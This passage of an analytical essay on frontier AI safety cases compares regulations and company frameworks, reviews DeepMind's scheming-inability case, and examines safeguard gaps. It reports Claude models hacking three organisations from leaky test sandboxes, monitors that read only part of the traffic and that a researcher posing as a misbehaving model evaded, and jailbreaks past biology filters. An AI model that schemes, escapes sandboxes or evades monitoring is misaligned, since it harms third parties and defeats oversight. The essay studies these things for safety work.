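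OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice, and they cover only training by reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

**Google DeepMind.** In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) defined a safety case as an assessable argument that severe risks from a model's critical capabilities "have been minimised to an acceptable level". A company governance body had to approve the safety case before the model's general release. A later version extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) followed in April 2026. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes its stronger security standard but calls the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

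Google DeepMind has promised the most traditional kind of safety case, in which the argument has to succeed before release. But the case is organised around capability levels, so a hazard that doesn't correspond to one has no obvious place in it.

| Document | List of hazards | Safeguards in place | Safeguards work | Independent review | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, European Commission | Four named risks and a search for others | Describe each one | Test them, including against attack | Required, with exceptions | Managers share responsibility; no signature |
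| SB 53, California | Catastrophic risks of a few kinds | Describe the approach; no false statements | Summarise risk assessments | Disclose any | Nobody named |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | No audit before release | Nobody named |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic | Selected catastrophic risks, taken together | Describe those in force | Assess the risk that remains | In some cases, or if the Trust requests it | An officer oversees the policy |
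| Preparedness Framework, OpenAI | Three tracked areas | Link them to each route to harm | Give evidence | Optional | Chief executive or delegate |
| Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind | Risks tied to set capability levels | Part of the safety case | Show that the risk is acceptable | Limited | A governance body |

None of the six requires what a nuclear inspector would recognise as a complete list of hazards. All start from very large harms, so they could miss a safeguard that caused many smaller ones. They are also weaker on whether safeguards are in place than on whether those safeguards work, the reverse of British defence guidance. A company could report excellent test results for a filter without showing that the filter runs on every route into the model.

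### Outside assessors and the White House accord

In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on dates for some of their promises under an accord with the Trump administration. Each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

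OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the groups can receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. This access could let them check whether a safeguard is in place instead of relying only on OpenAI's description.

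The evaluators' access to people is more restricted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that they would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat and that only two groups seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

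Restrictions like this can keep concerns from the people who need to hear them, as happened on Ajax. An assessor who can talk freely to an engineer may learn that someone switched off a safeguard last month. Apollo has some protection for its findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a conclusion just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removal affects what readers can judge.

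### Proposals in Congress

Three bills would go further than the state laws, though none had passed by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the closest to a nuclear licence. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

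The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, giving them a financial reason to find hazards outside the official list. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which time companies might have replaced the models that prompted it.

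### Reasons for requiring less

OpenAI says that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. An engineer can calculate how fast a fire damper closes, and the next damper of the same type will behave similarly. But developers can't yet derive a model's behaviour from its design, and test results for one model may not hold for its successor.

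This is a good reason to doubt precise failure rates for safeguards, but a weaker reason to leave out evidence that the safeguards are in place. Checking whether a filter covers every service, or whether a sandbox can reach the internet, is demanding engineering, but it doesn't require a theory of how models work. In older industries, weak evidence is also a reason to restrict use.

The companies also point to competition. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that some mitigators have much less value to society unless every relevant developer adopts them. Anthropic made a similar argument for its 2026 changes, that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful may set the pace. This could justify releasing a model with more residual risk than the company would like, but it doesn't justify hiding the size of that risk.

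The European code recognises that the best methods for making these models safe are still developing, so detailed rules could soon be out of date. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required yearly independent audits. He objected that it applied stringent standards to large models even when they did only basic tasks, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which is less strict and relies mainly on disclosure.

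Disclosure can help regulators learn which evidence is useful before they make it compulsory. British nuclear inspectors can judge a safety case partly because they have seen many others, while the new AI offices have seen few. But these offices will learn little if companies disclose only summaries that leave out the tests and the doubts.

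## Whether frontier AI safety cases account for all the hazards

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In April 2026 an outside team published a detailed review comparing the case with what older industries would expect.

Google DeepMind argues that, to cause severe harm, a model with the wrong aims would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and a basic understanding of its own situation. It concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm because the model lacks at least one of these abilities. Google DeepMind based the first claim on published research and its own threat models, which are accounts of how harm could come about. It based the claim that the model lacks an ability on tests whose tasks were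 meant to stand in for real ones.

Because a model would need both abilities, the conclusion still holds if the company is wrong about only one. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it doesn't understand its situation. If errors in the two judgements are independent, there is a 1% chance that the model has both abilities. If one flaw undermines both sets of tests, the chance could be as high as 10%. A shared flaw is plausible because the same company designed both sets.

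In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the argument using Assurance 2.0, the method built around searching for defeaters. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the two groups had little other contact.

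Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the group would not settle too quickly on one view. These first lists included many of the main problems. The team says with closer contact it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further.

The reviewers also praised the clear main claim, which avoids the harder task of proving that the model has the right aims. They found the tests thoughtful and welcomed Google DeepMind's decision to release them for others to use. They also found the company unusually open about how its argument worked and about some of the doubts that could defeat it.

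### What the Gemini case left undefined

The reviewers could not determine the purpose of the case. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests it played a part in the release. But a later version of Google DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a case supporting a decision to deploy. If Google DeepMind meant the case only as research, many of the gaps are ordinary limits of a first attempt.

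The case also doesn't define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind had written that society should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society agrees on a definition, the company has to state what scale of harm its case covers. For their review, they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

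The case also does not describe the system it covers. The reviewers drew up their own description of an AI system in use inside a company, with eleven components, including the language model, its memory, the tools it can use, its access permissions, the monitors, and the people who assign and check its work. Google DeepMind tested only the language model. A model that lacks an ability by itself might gain some of it from the other components, for example if its memory lets it build up knowledge of the company over many tasks.

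According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, a different model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Someone using Fable may therefore get answers from three models, and a safety case whose boundary includes only one of them would not cover the product.

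The setting is also unclear, because the case is about "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and services such as Search and Android. The hazards of using a model in a research team's notebook are very different from those of using it in the software behind billions of phones.

Google DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months, but set no measurable condition that would end the case sooner. This is a particular problem for an inability argument, because the case weakens each time a new model gets better at planning or at understanding its situation. Unlike an oil company, which doesn't try to make its fire dampers slower, an AI developer seeks these improvements because they make the model more useful.

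### The missing hazard analysis

Google DeepMind described three threat models: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers call these a useful start, but they found no published register with causes, consequences and severity ratings, and no argument that the three cover everything important. They also found no target for how low the risk should be and no figure for the residual risk.

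Without a hazard analysis, there was no basis for derived safety requirements, which are specific things a system must or must not do to control a hazard. If the hazard is faulty code from the model running in a live service, one requirement could be that a second engineer approves all the model's code before it goes live. A test could then measure how many planted faults the engineers catch, and the risk target would determine how many they need to catch. The Gemini tests aren't linked to requirements and a risk target in this way, so a reader can't tell how good the results needed to be.

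The company may have some of these documents but keep them private. Barrett and colleagues say only that they did not have access to any. They recommend that developers who must keep evidence confidential say that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers.

The reviewers then found that the published test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the two abilities in real use. Support for the second claim was weak partly because Google DeepMind had not shown that the model performed as well as it could. The reviewers chose not to publish numerical scores because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

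The reviewers' less important complaints include many departures from the rules of a particular notation for safety arguments, such as attaching evidence to a claim without explaining in writing why it supports the claim. A sound case could still break these rules. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, helped create Assurance 2.0, so the team was not neutral about method. But the missing system boundary and hazard analysis would be problems under any method. The reviewers say these gaps reflect the state of the whole field, not just Google DeepMind.

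### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm depends on the claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause such harm. If ordinary employees can't, then a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled people. The reviewers found little support for this except a short comparison with human staff, and they gave two counterexamples.

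On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. By one estimate, the losses in Britain alone were $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a change that the normal checks failed to stop, even though nobody had to hide anything.

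Only the CrowdStrike incident meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, but one counterexample is enough to disprove the "cannot" claim. Knight Capital's losses fell short of the definition, at less than half of $1 billion, but that incident still shows how little time people may have to react.

Both were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about employees who intend harm, who may attract attention in ways that someone making an honest mistake would not. But a check that misses a dangerous change made by accident would also miss the same change made deliberately. The examples therefore weaken the claim that exceptional stealth is necessary, but they don't show how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

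Google DeepMind could replace "cannot" with "very rarely", but it would then need to give a rate. If one approved software change in 100 million caused damage on this scale, a company whose AI agents made 10 million changes a year would expect one such event every ten years. Someone would then have to judge whether that residual risk is acceptable, which is unnecessary in an argument based on "cannot".

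How much the counterexamples matter also depends on what the case is meant to cover. Its text mostly discusses severe harm through scheming, but the main claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". If the model caused an outage like CrowdStrike's by mistake, without scheming, that would contradict the diagram's claim but not a claim limited to scheming. The reviewers understood that the company chose the broader wording on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the model's aims.

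If so, the case relies on human oversight as a mitigator as well as on an inability argument, and the oversight needs evidence of its own. The reviewers found no details of who checks the model's work, how quickly those people can step in or who can shut the model down. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reply to the review.

### Hazards below the catastrophic

A second critique, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* from the University of York (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), argues that most safety cases proposed for frontier AI begin too late. Researchers test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing seriously wrong. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during a test.

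They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to older industries, which makes sense only if the researchers also adopt those industries' methods. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't prove that the methods work. Habli himself has called the evidence for the value of safety cases poor.

Feakins and colleagues' most useful question is what belongs on the list of hazards. Many proposals for AI safety cases consider only harms that reach thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues ask whether accidentally training a model towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the model could do billions of dollars of damage, and who would decide. They also mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which could cause psychological harm without causing a catastrophe.

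A hazard register records each hazard and its severity in separate fields. A model with the wrong goal is a hazard whether it damages a spreadsheet or a power grid, and the severity determines how much effort the hazard deserves. If a company applies a severity threshold before listing hazards, it may never record one whose consequences grow as the model gains more access.

Feakins and colleagues note that if a release had even a tiny chance of ending humanity, its severity might seem infinite. They suggest that the ALARP test helps, because it lets a developer stop reducing a risk when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm counts as infinite, no cost could be grossly disproportionate to even the smallest reduction. The test works only after someone has given the harm a finite value or set a separate limit on how likely it may be.

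The three also show why hazards need cross-references. In their worked example, a model has learned about dangerous weapons from its training data. Developers train it on people's ratings of its replies, which reduces harmful answers but can also make the model more sycophantic. The risk owner may decide to accept that. Like MCAS on the 737 MAX, the mitigator introduces a new hazard, which needs its own entry in the register.

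### System cards as partial hazard registers

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers already do some of the work of keeping a hazard register. Developers run evaluations, write about safety concerns and publish system cards, which describe a model's risks and what the company did about them. A good card can supply several of the fields in a register entry, including the hazard description, mitigators and test results.

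Some cards also change after release, as a register should. OpenAI (2026) added new alignment results to its card for GPT-6 Astra on 22 September, and a week later an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that use the same model. These agents may present different hazards from a chatbot that waits for questions, so it makes sense to record the new use.

A card is still a poor substitute for a full hazard register. Each card covers one model, but a hazard may persist across several. Cards also aren't designed to track unfinished actions. They mainly report what the company has tested, so readers may not notice that a hazard was never tested for. Developers may keep fuller records internally, but outside readers can't check them.

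Feakins and colleagues also drew an example safety argument for two hazards: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the diagram covers mitigators during development, at release and afterwards, which is broader than a set of final tests. However, two hazards can't support the top claim that the system does not lead to catastrophe, and they acknowledge that there are others. A complete version would need evidence that the list of hazards is long enough, and an account of how one hazard might affect another.

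### What three companies' documents cover

The categories in recent documents give some idea of how far developers have got in accounting for hazards. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through Anthropic's November system card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The table's OpenAI entry uses the GPT-6 Astra card and its summary. The Google DeepMind entry uses Barrett and colleagues' description of the September 2025 version of the company's safety framework. A framework covers every model, so it is less detailed than a card for one release.

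| Developer | Document | Hazard categories include |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Biological threats; autonomy; misalignment; cybersecurity; harmful requests; influence campaigns; outsiders' instructions hidden in material an agent reads |
| OpenAI | Card and summary for GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity; misalignment; misuse of agents, such as for fraud or planning violence; situations where danger comes from the context; users under 18 |
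| Google DeepMind | 2025 framework | Misuse; AI research and development; misalignment |

The two cards cover much more than catastrophic risks. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than an earlier model. A company's documents can therefore include hazards that a legal definition of catastrophe leaves out, even if the company's formal safety framework doesn't track them.

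Some hazards fit none of Google DeepMind's three categories. One example from Barrett and colleagues is misuse combined with misalignment, where a person with bad intentions uses a model that also has the wrong aims. Other work by the company discusses harm from mistakes and from interactions among many AI agents, but the framework covers neither. Barrett and colleagues add that unreliability alone could cause severe harm, even if no one has bad intentions.

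These hazards are missed because the categories mostly describe causes. "Misuse" means a person wanted the harm, "misalignment" that the model's aims were wrong, and "mistake" that nobody intended the harm. Any of the three could leave the same dangerous code running in the same bank. If a separate team handles each cause, each may assume another team is checking the code before it goes live.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, addresses part of this problem. It includes a separate claim that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, which covers one way a person's bad intentions and a model's wrong aims could combine. The report also claims that "Threat modeling is sufficient", the kind of explicit claim Rushby recommended, and a further section covers considerations outside the report's scope.

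Anthropic's November card presents the alignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment, which saves readers from rereading the whole argument. But this approach can miss the combined effect of many changes across releases, as with the 737 MAX. Anthropic's periodic risk reports could correct for this if each one reassesses the whole risk from scratch.

The same model can also present different hazards in different products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one model, but that everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Customer selection therefore has to control some of the risks in Mythos that filters control in Fable, so a hazard register would need separate entries for the two.

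Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and that applications built with the models also go through launch reviews. Separate reviews can catch more hazards than a single review, but model reviewers can't know every later use, and application reviewers may assume the model is safe. Someone has to be responsible for the hazards that appear only when the model and application are combined. On Ajax, nobody was responsible for the hazards that appeared when the headset was used in the vehicle.

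### Applying STPA to frontier AI

AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) tested whether STPA, the method in which analysts examine each command in a system to determine when it would be unsafe, could serve as one.

Mylius analysed an imagined AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company, taken from an earlier sketch of a safety case. Mylius first listed six losses the company would want to avoid, such as losing trade secrets or breaking the law, and 18 hazards that could lead to them. Mylius then diagrammed who or what gives commands to whom, including developers, a human auditor, monitoring software and the agent itself. The analysis followed one hazard in detail, the agent sending sensitive data outside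 the company, and covered four unsafe commands that Mylius had picked.

Two of the results are scenarios that a test of the model alone would miss. In one, staff know that they should shut the agent down but delay because the company wants to finish urgent research, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In the other, a command to reset the agent only partly works because of a software bug, and nothing reports the failure. Because these problems lie in the organisation and in ordinary software, both could occur even if every claim about the model's abilities were true.

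The second scenario also shows how a hazard search can produce a requirement. Once analysts know that a reset might fail silently, they can require the system to confirm each reset and stop work if no confirmation arrives. An engineer can test this requirement without resolving difficult questions about the model's goals.

Mylius's study shows that STPA can find important causes, but not that it finds more than other methods would. No second team used a different method, and the original safety case sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius does not claim that STPA is the only systematic method that could find these causes. A fair trial would give the same system to several teams, some using STPA and some using the usual workshops, and compare their lists.

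Companies that release a new model every few months are most likely to object that STPA takes too much work. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, although important defects are easier to recognise after an incident than before one, and the service was not a frontier AI model. Developers could reduce the work by starting with the worst losses and reusing much of the diagram for the next model.

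*From Silos to Systems* (2024) presents another adaptation of STPA, called PHASE. It adjusts the method for difficulties common in AI: people can't easily see how the system works, don't know everything it can do, and face a huge variety of outputs. The researchers found that PHASE could reveal sources of harm in both the development and use of an AI system. This would partly answer the York team's complaint that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release.

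### An illustrative register for a coding agent

The register below is a made-up example. A payments company uses an AI agent to write and edit the company's software, and engineers review each change before it goes live. Each row describes a dangerous state, so that mistakes, misuse and misalignment can appear together as its causes.

| Hazard | Causes | Mitigators | Evidence | Owner and status | Effect on other hazards |
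|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-01. Harmful code is running in the payment service. | The agent makes a mistake; someone with a staff account asks for harmful code; the agent has the wrong goal. | Automated tests and human review, both in place. | Reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted mistakes. | Head of payments. Open. | Faulty code can expose customer data (C-02). |
| C-02. Customer data is where outsiders can read it. | The agent copies real data into a test file; it follows instructions that an outsider put in a document. | Human review, in place. Data scanner, planned. | The same trial of reviewers. None for the scanner. | Head of security. Open. | Exposed passwords can let an intruder change the code (C-01). |
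| C-03. The agent has access that its task doesn't need. | An engineer grants broad access to save time; nobody withdraws it. | Access that expires after each task, planned. | None. | Head of infrastructure. Open. | Makes C-01 and C-02 three times as likely. |
| C-04. Engineers don't understand the code they review. | The agent wrote most of it; experienced staff have left. | Engineers write some of the code themselves, in 2 of 5 teams. | None. | Head of engineering. Open. | Reviewers catch 50% of problems instead of 90%. |

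Suppose that without human review, C-01 would cause 0.4 serious incidents a year and C-02 another 0.3. If reviewers catch 90% of the problems, the total falls to 0.07 a year, or about one incident every 14 years. That figure depends on the agent having only the access it needs and on the engineers understanding the code.

| Condition | Serious incidents a year | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| Neither C-03 nor C-04 | 0.07 | 14 years |
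| C-03 only | 0.21 | 5 years |
| C-04 only | 0.35 | 3 years |
| Both | 1.05 | year |

Excess access and poor understanding cause no incidents by themselves, so a manager who read C-03 or C-04 alone might give it a low priority. Together they make a serious incident 15 times as likely. The calculation assumes that the two effects multiply, which the company would need to check. If engineers who understand the code poorly also tend to grant the agent more access, the two conditions will often occur together.

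The register also shows that the company relies heavily on human review, the only mitigator in place for C-02 and one of two for C-01. The trial with planted faults used ordinary mistakes. Reviewers might do worse with code written to cause harm, so the 90% figure covers only one of the three causes listed for C-01. The company would need separate trials for the other two before it claimed that review works as well against them.

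If both conditions are present, introducing expiring access would cut the rate from 1.05 to 0.35 incidents a year. Restoring the reviewers' understanding would cut it further, to 0.21, but could take years of training and practice. The company could introduce expiring access first and limit how many changes the agent may submit each day until reviewers catch 90% of problems again.

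## Whether frontier AI developers show that their safeguards are in place and work

Frontier AI developers publish more evidence about how well their safeguards resist attack than about where those safeguards are running. In 2026, Anthropic and other companies found places where a safeguard was missing, and some of these gaps had lasted several months.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members train frontier models. Its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes five kinds of safeguard. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, train it to refuse harmful requests, detect and block dangerous use, control who has access, and help governments and others prepare defences.

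Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model has serious limits. Removing material about diseases from the training data would make the model less useful for developing vaccines, and it might still piece together something dangerous from harmless sources. Developers can also make a trained model forget a subject, but this may be easy to reverse. They therefore rely more on safeguards around the finished model, such as filters and access limits, which they can test more reliably but could leave switched off.

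### Filters that did not run everywhere

Anthropic protects its stronger models with classifiers, filters that read requests and answers and block help with biological weapons. Its February 2026 risk report describes two ways the company checked that these filters were on. Anthropic regularly sent the same test prompts to its own service and to the versions on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and verified that each blocked the same content. It also periodically inventoried the models it had deployed. A safety inspector would recognise both checks as evidence that the safeguards were in place.

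Some people had access without the filters by design. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users had them, and a version for people with US security clearances didn't require the filters. Vetting replaces the filters for these users, so the safety case needs evidence that the vetting works.

However, the February list of routes into the models left out the separate feedback platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. The filters did not run on these platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the filters, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes its figures from Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, five times as many as under the largest company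 exemption. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

The February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so every test on the routes it listed could pass without covering those platforms. The mistake resembles the omission of two fire dampers from the oil platform's maintenance list.

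Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model check every message people had sent through the platforms in those months for signs that anyone had misused the access. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses.

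Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That is plausible, but depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could measure this by mixing known harmful conversations in with the rest and counting how many of them the model flags. The company also wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist, and it corrected its February rating of the biological risk from "very low" to "low".

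An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but nearly all of the exposure came before the tip.

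### Test environments with a way out

When a developer tests how well a model can hack, a sandbox is supposed to keep it away from real computers. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during such tests, which staff discovered by reviewing about 141,000 test runs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Meta. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let the model reach the internet during tests by Irregular, a security start-up. Google disclosed its case in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, though the attacks had taken place in May.

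A follow-up letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office focuses on how long the company took to notice the incidents. By Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

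Three incidents in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000, so someone who read 3,000 runs at random would have had about a 6% chance of seeing one. Before the first run, staff could have checked whether the test machines could reach the internet, which would have been far easier. Evidence that a safeguard is in place is often easier to get than evidence about what happens without it.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company responded by extending its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents and starting to build controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Because the incidents took place on other organisations' systems, it also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Under the standard for implementation, each commitment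 counts only as a plan until someone inspects that organisation's test machines.

### Monitors that read only part of the traffic

Monitoring inside the companies also has gaps. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the August report's account of how Anthropic monitors its models in use, with automated monitors reading all the output from some widely used coding tools, a sample of other traffic and none of the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of the gaps.

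The report also gives error rates, which developers seldom publish. A second stage of automated checks cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, leaving around 50 cases a week for people to review. It also discards real problems, and in two of the cases Anthropic measured it discarded most of them. Mowshowitz argues that this is tolerable if the losses are random, because a model that misbehaves often will still get caught. The losses matter much more if the checks always miss one type of misbehaviour.

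According to METR (2026), one of its researchers, working inside Anthropic and playing the part of a misbehaving model, defeated the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR expects current models to find the monitors very hard to defeat.

### How well the filters stop misuse

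Bug bounties provide some of the best public evidence on the strength of Anthropic's filters, because testers adapt each attempt and earn money if they succeed. Approved hackers, bound by a confidentiality agreement, try to get useful answers to eight harmful biology questions. An automated check determines whether the answers are informative enough to count. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any question in the area. An average of more than 100 hackers a month were active between May 2025 and the February report. Before any major change to the filters, Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bounty on the new version.

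The hackers and other outside testers got past the safeguards. Anthropic describes the number of universal jailbreaks as limited and says that most seemed to make the model's answers worse, though it bases this on limited testing. It had fixed all but the most recent. The rule for failure-free trials can't give a bound here because some attacks succeeded, and the public report doesn't include the number of successful attacks or the hours spent on them. Eight questions are also a narrow sample of what an attacker might ask.

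Anthropic's main claim is a 2025 prediction that a strong jailbreak would be publicly available on at most 10% to 20% of days. A filter that people could bypass that often would be a poor mitigator by industrial standards. Anthropic thought the risk would still be low because making a biological weapon takes months, and a non-expert would probably need help throughout.

Under the prediction, someone would have access for between nine and 18 days of a 90-day project. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know whether someone could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Up to February 2026, the company knew of no public universal jailbreak against these filters, which was a better record than predicted. It was less sure about private ones. Its contractors search criminal markets for them, but finding none could mean either that none exist or that the contractors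 couldn't get into the markets where they are sold.

Repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped. As with the month-long repairs to a subsea valve, slower repairs leave the safeguard defective for longer. If testers found four universal jailbreaks a year, each took 30 days to fix and the repairs didn't overlap, a known jailbreak would work on 120 days, or a third of the year. With three-day repairs, that would fall to 12 days, or about 3%. These are upper limits on exposure to those four jailbreaks, because an attacker would still have to find or buy the technique.

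The harm from a bypass also depends on how much the model would help. In one trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results:

| Help available | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, safeguards removed | 42% | 1.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4, safeguards removed | 63% | 2.5 times |

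Every participant who used Opus 4 made errors that would have ruined the plan. The result was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, but the company put the stronger filters on Opus 4 anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. It didn't repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the February report. Opus 4.6 already had the filters, so a new trial wasn't needed to decide whether to add them, but without one there is no up-to-date estimate of what an attacker would gain by getting past them.

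Misuse in practice is another kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. These cases involve real adversaries, which no bounty can fully imitate, but they include only the misuse that Anthropic caught. If police forces or other companies kept their own lists of people misusing Claude, the overlap with Anthropic's list could give a rough estimate of the number missed, as with two teams searching separately for hazards.

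### Whether the layers fail separately

Developers usually describe their safeguards as layers. The Frontier Model Forum says its members test them individually and together, because parts that work correctly alone can create a weakness when combined. The evidence published so far includes several failures shared between layers and does not demonstrate that any two layers are independent.

The clearest example of safeguards failing together is on the contractor platforms, where one software flag, meant for internal use only, switched off both the filters and the logging. The traffic therefore never reached the systems that might have detected a problem. Suppose the filters miss 1% of dangerous requests and later review misses 10% of those. If the two layers fail independently, 0.1% of dangerous requests get past both. But if the flag covers 0.5% of dangerous requests, both layers miss all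 of those, and the total rises to about 0.6%, six times as high.

Refusal training adds little against a determined attacker. Anthropic says that widely known jailbreaks can get around it on most of today's models, so protection depends mostly on the filters. The company also observes that many of the jailbreaks testers found against the filters exploit overlapping weaknesses. One weakness may therefore let several attacks through, though fixing it may block them.

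The August report's argument about the models' own aims has a similar dependence. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as complicated reasoning that leaves no trace in their written thoughts. Many later claims rely on tests and monitors that a model with such abilities might fool. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic notes that if the first claim is false, many of the others fail too. Stating this in the report is good practice because it shows reviewers which claim most needs checking.

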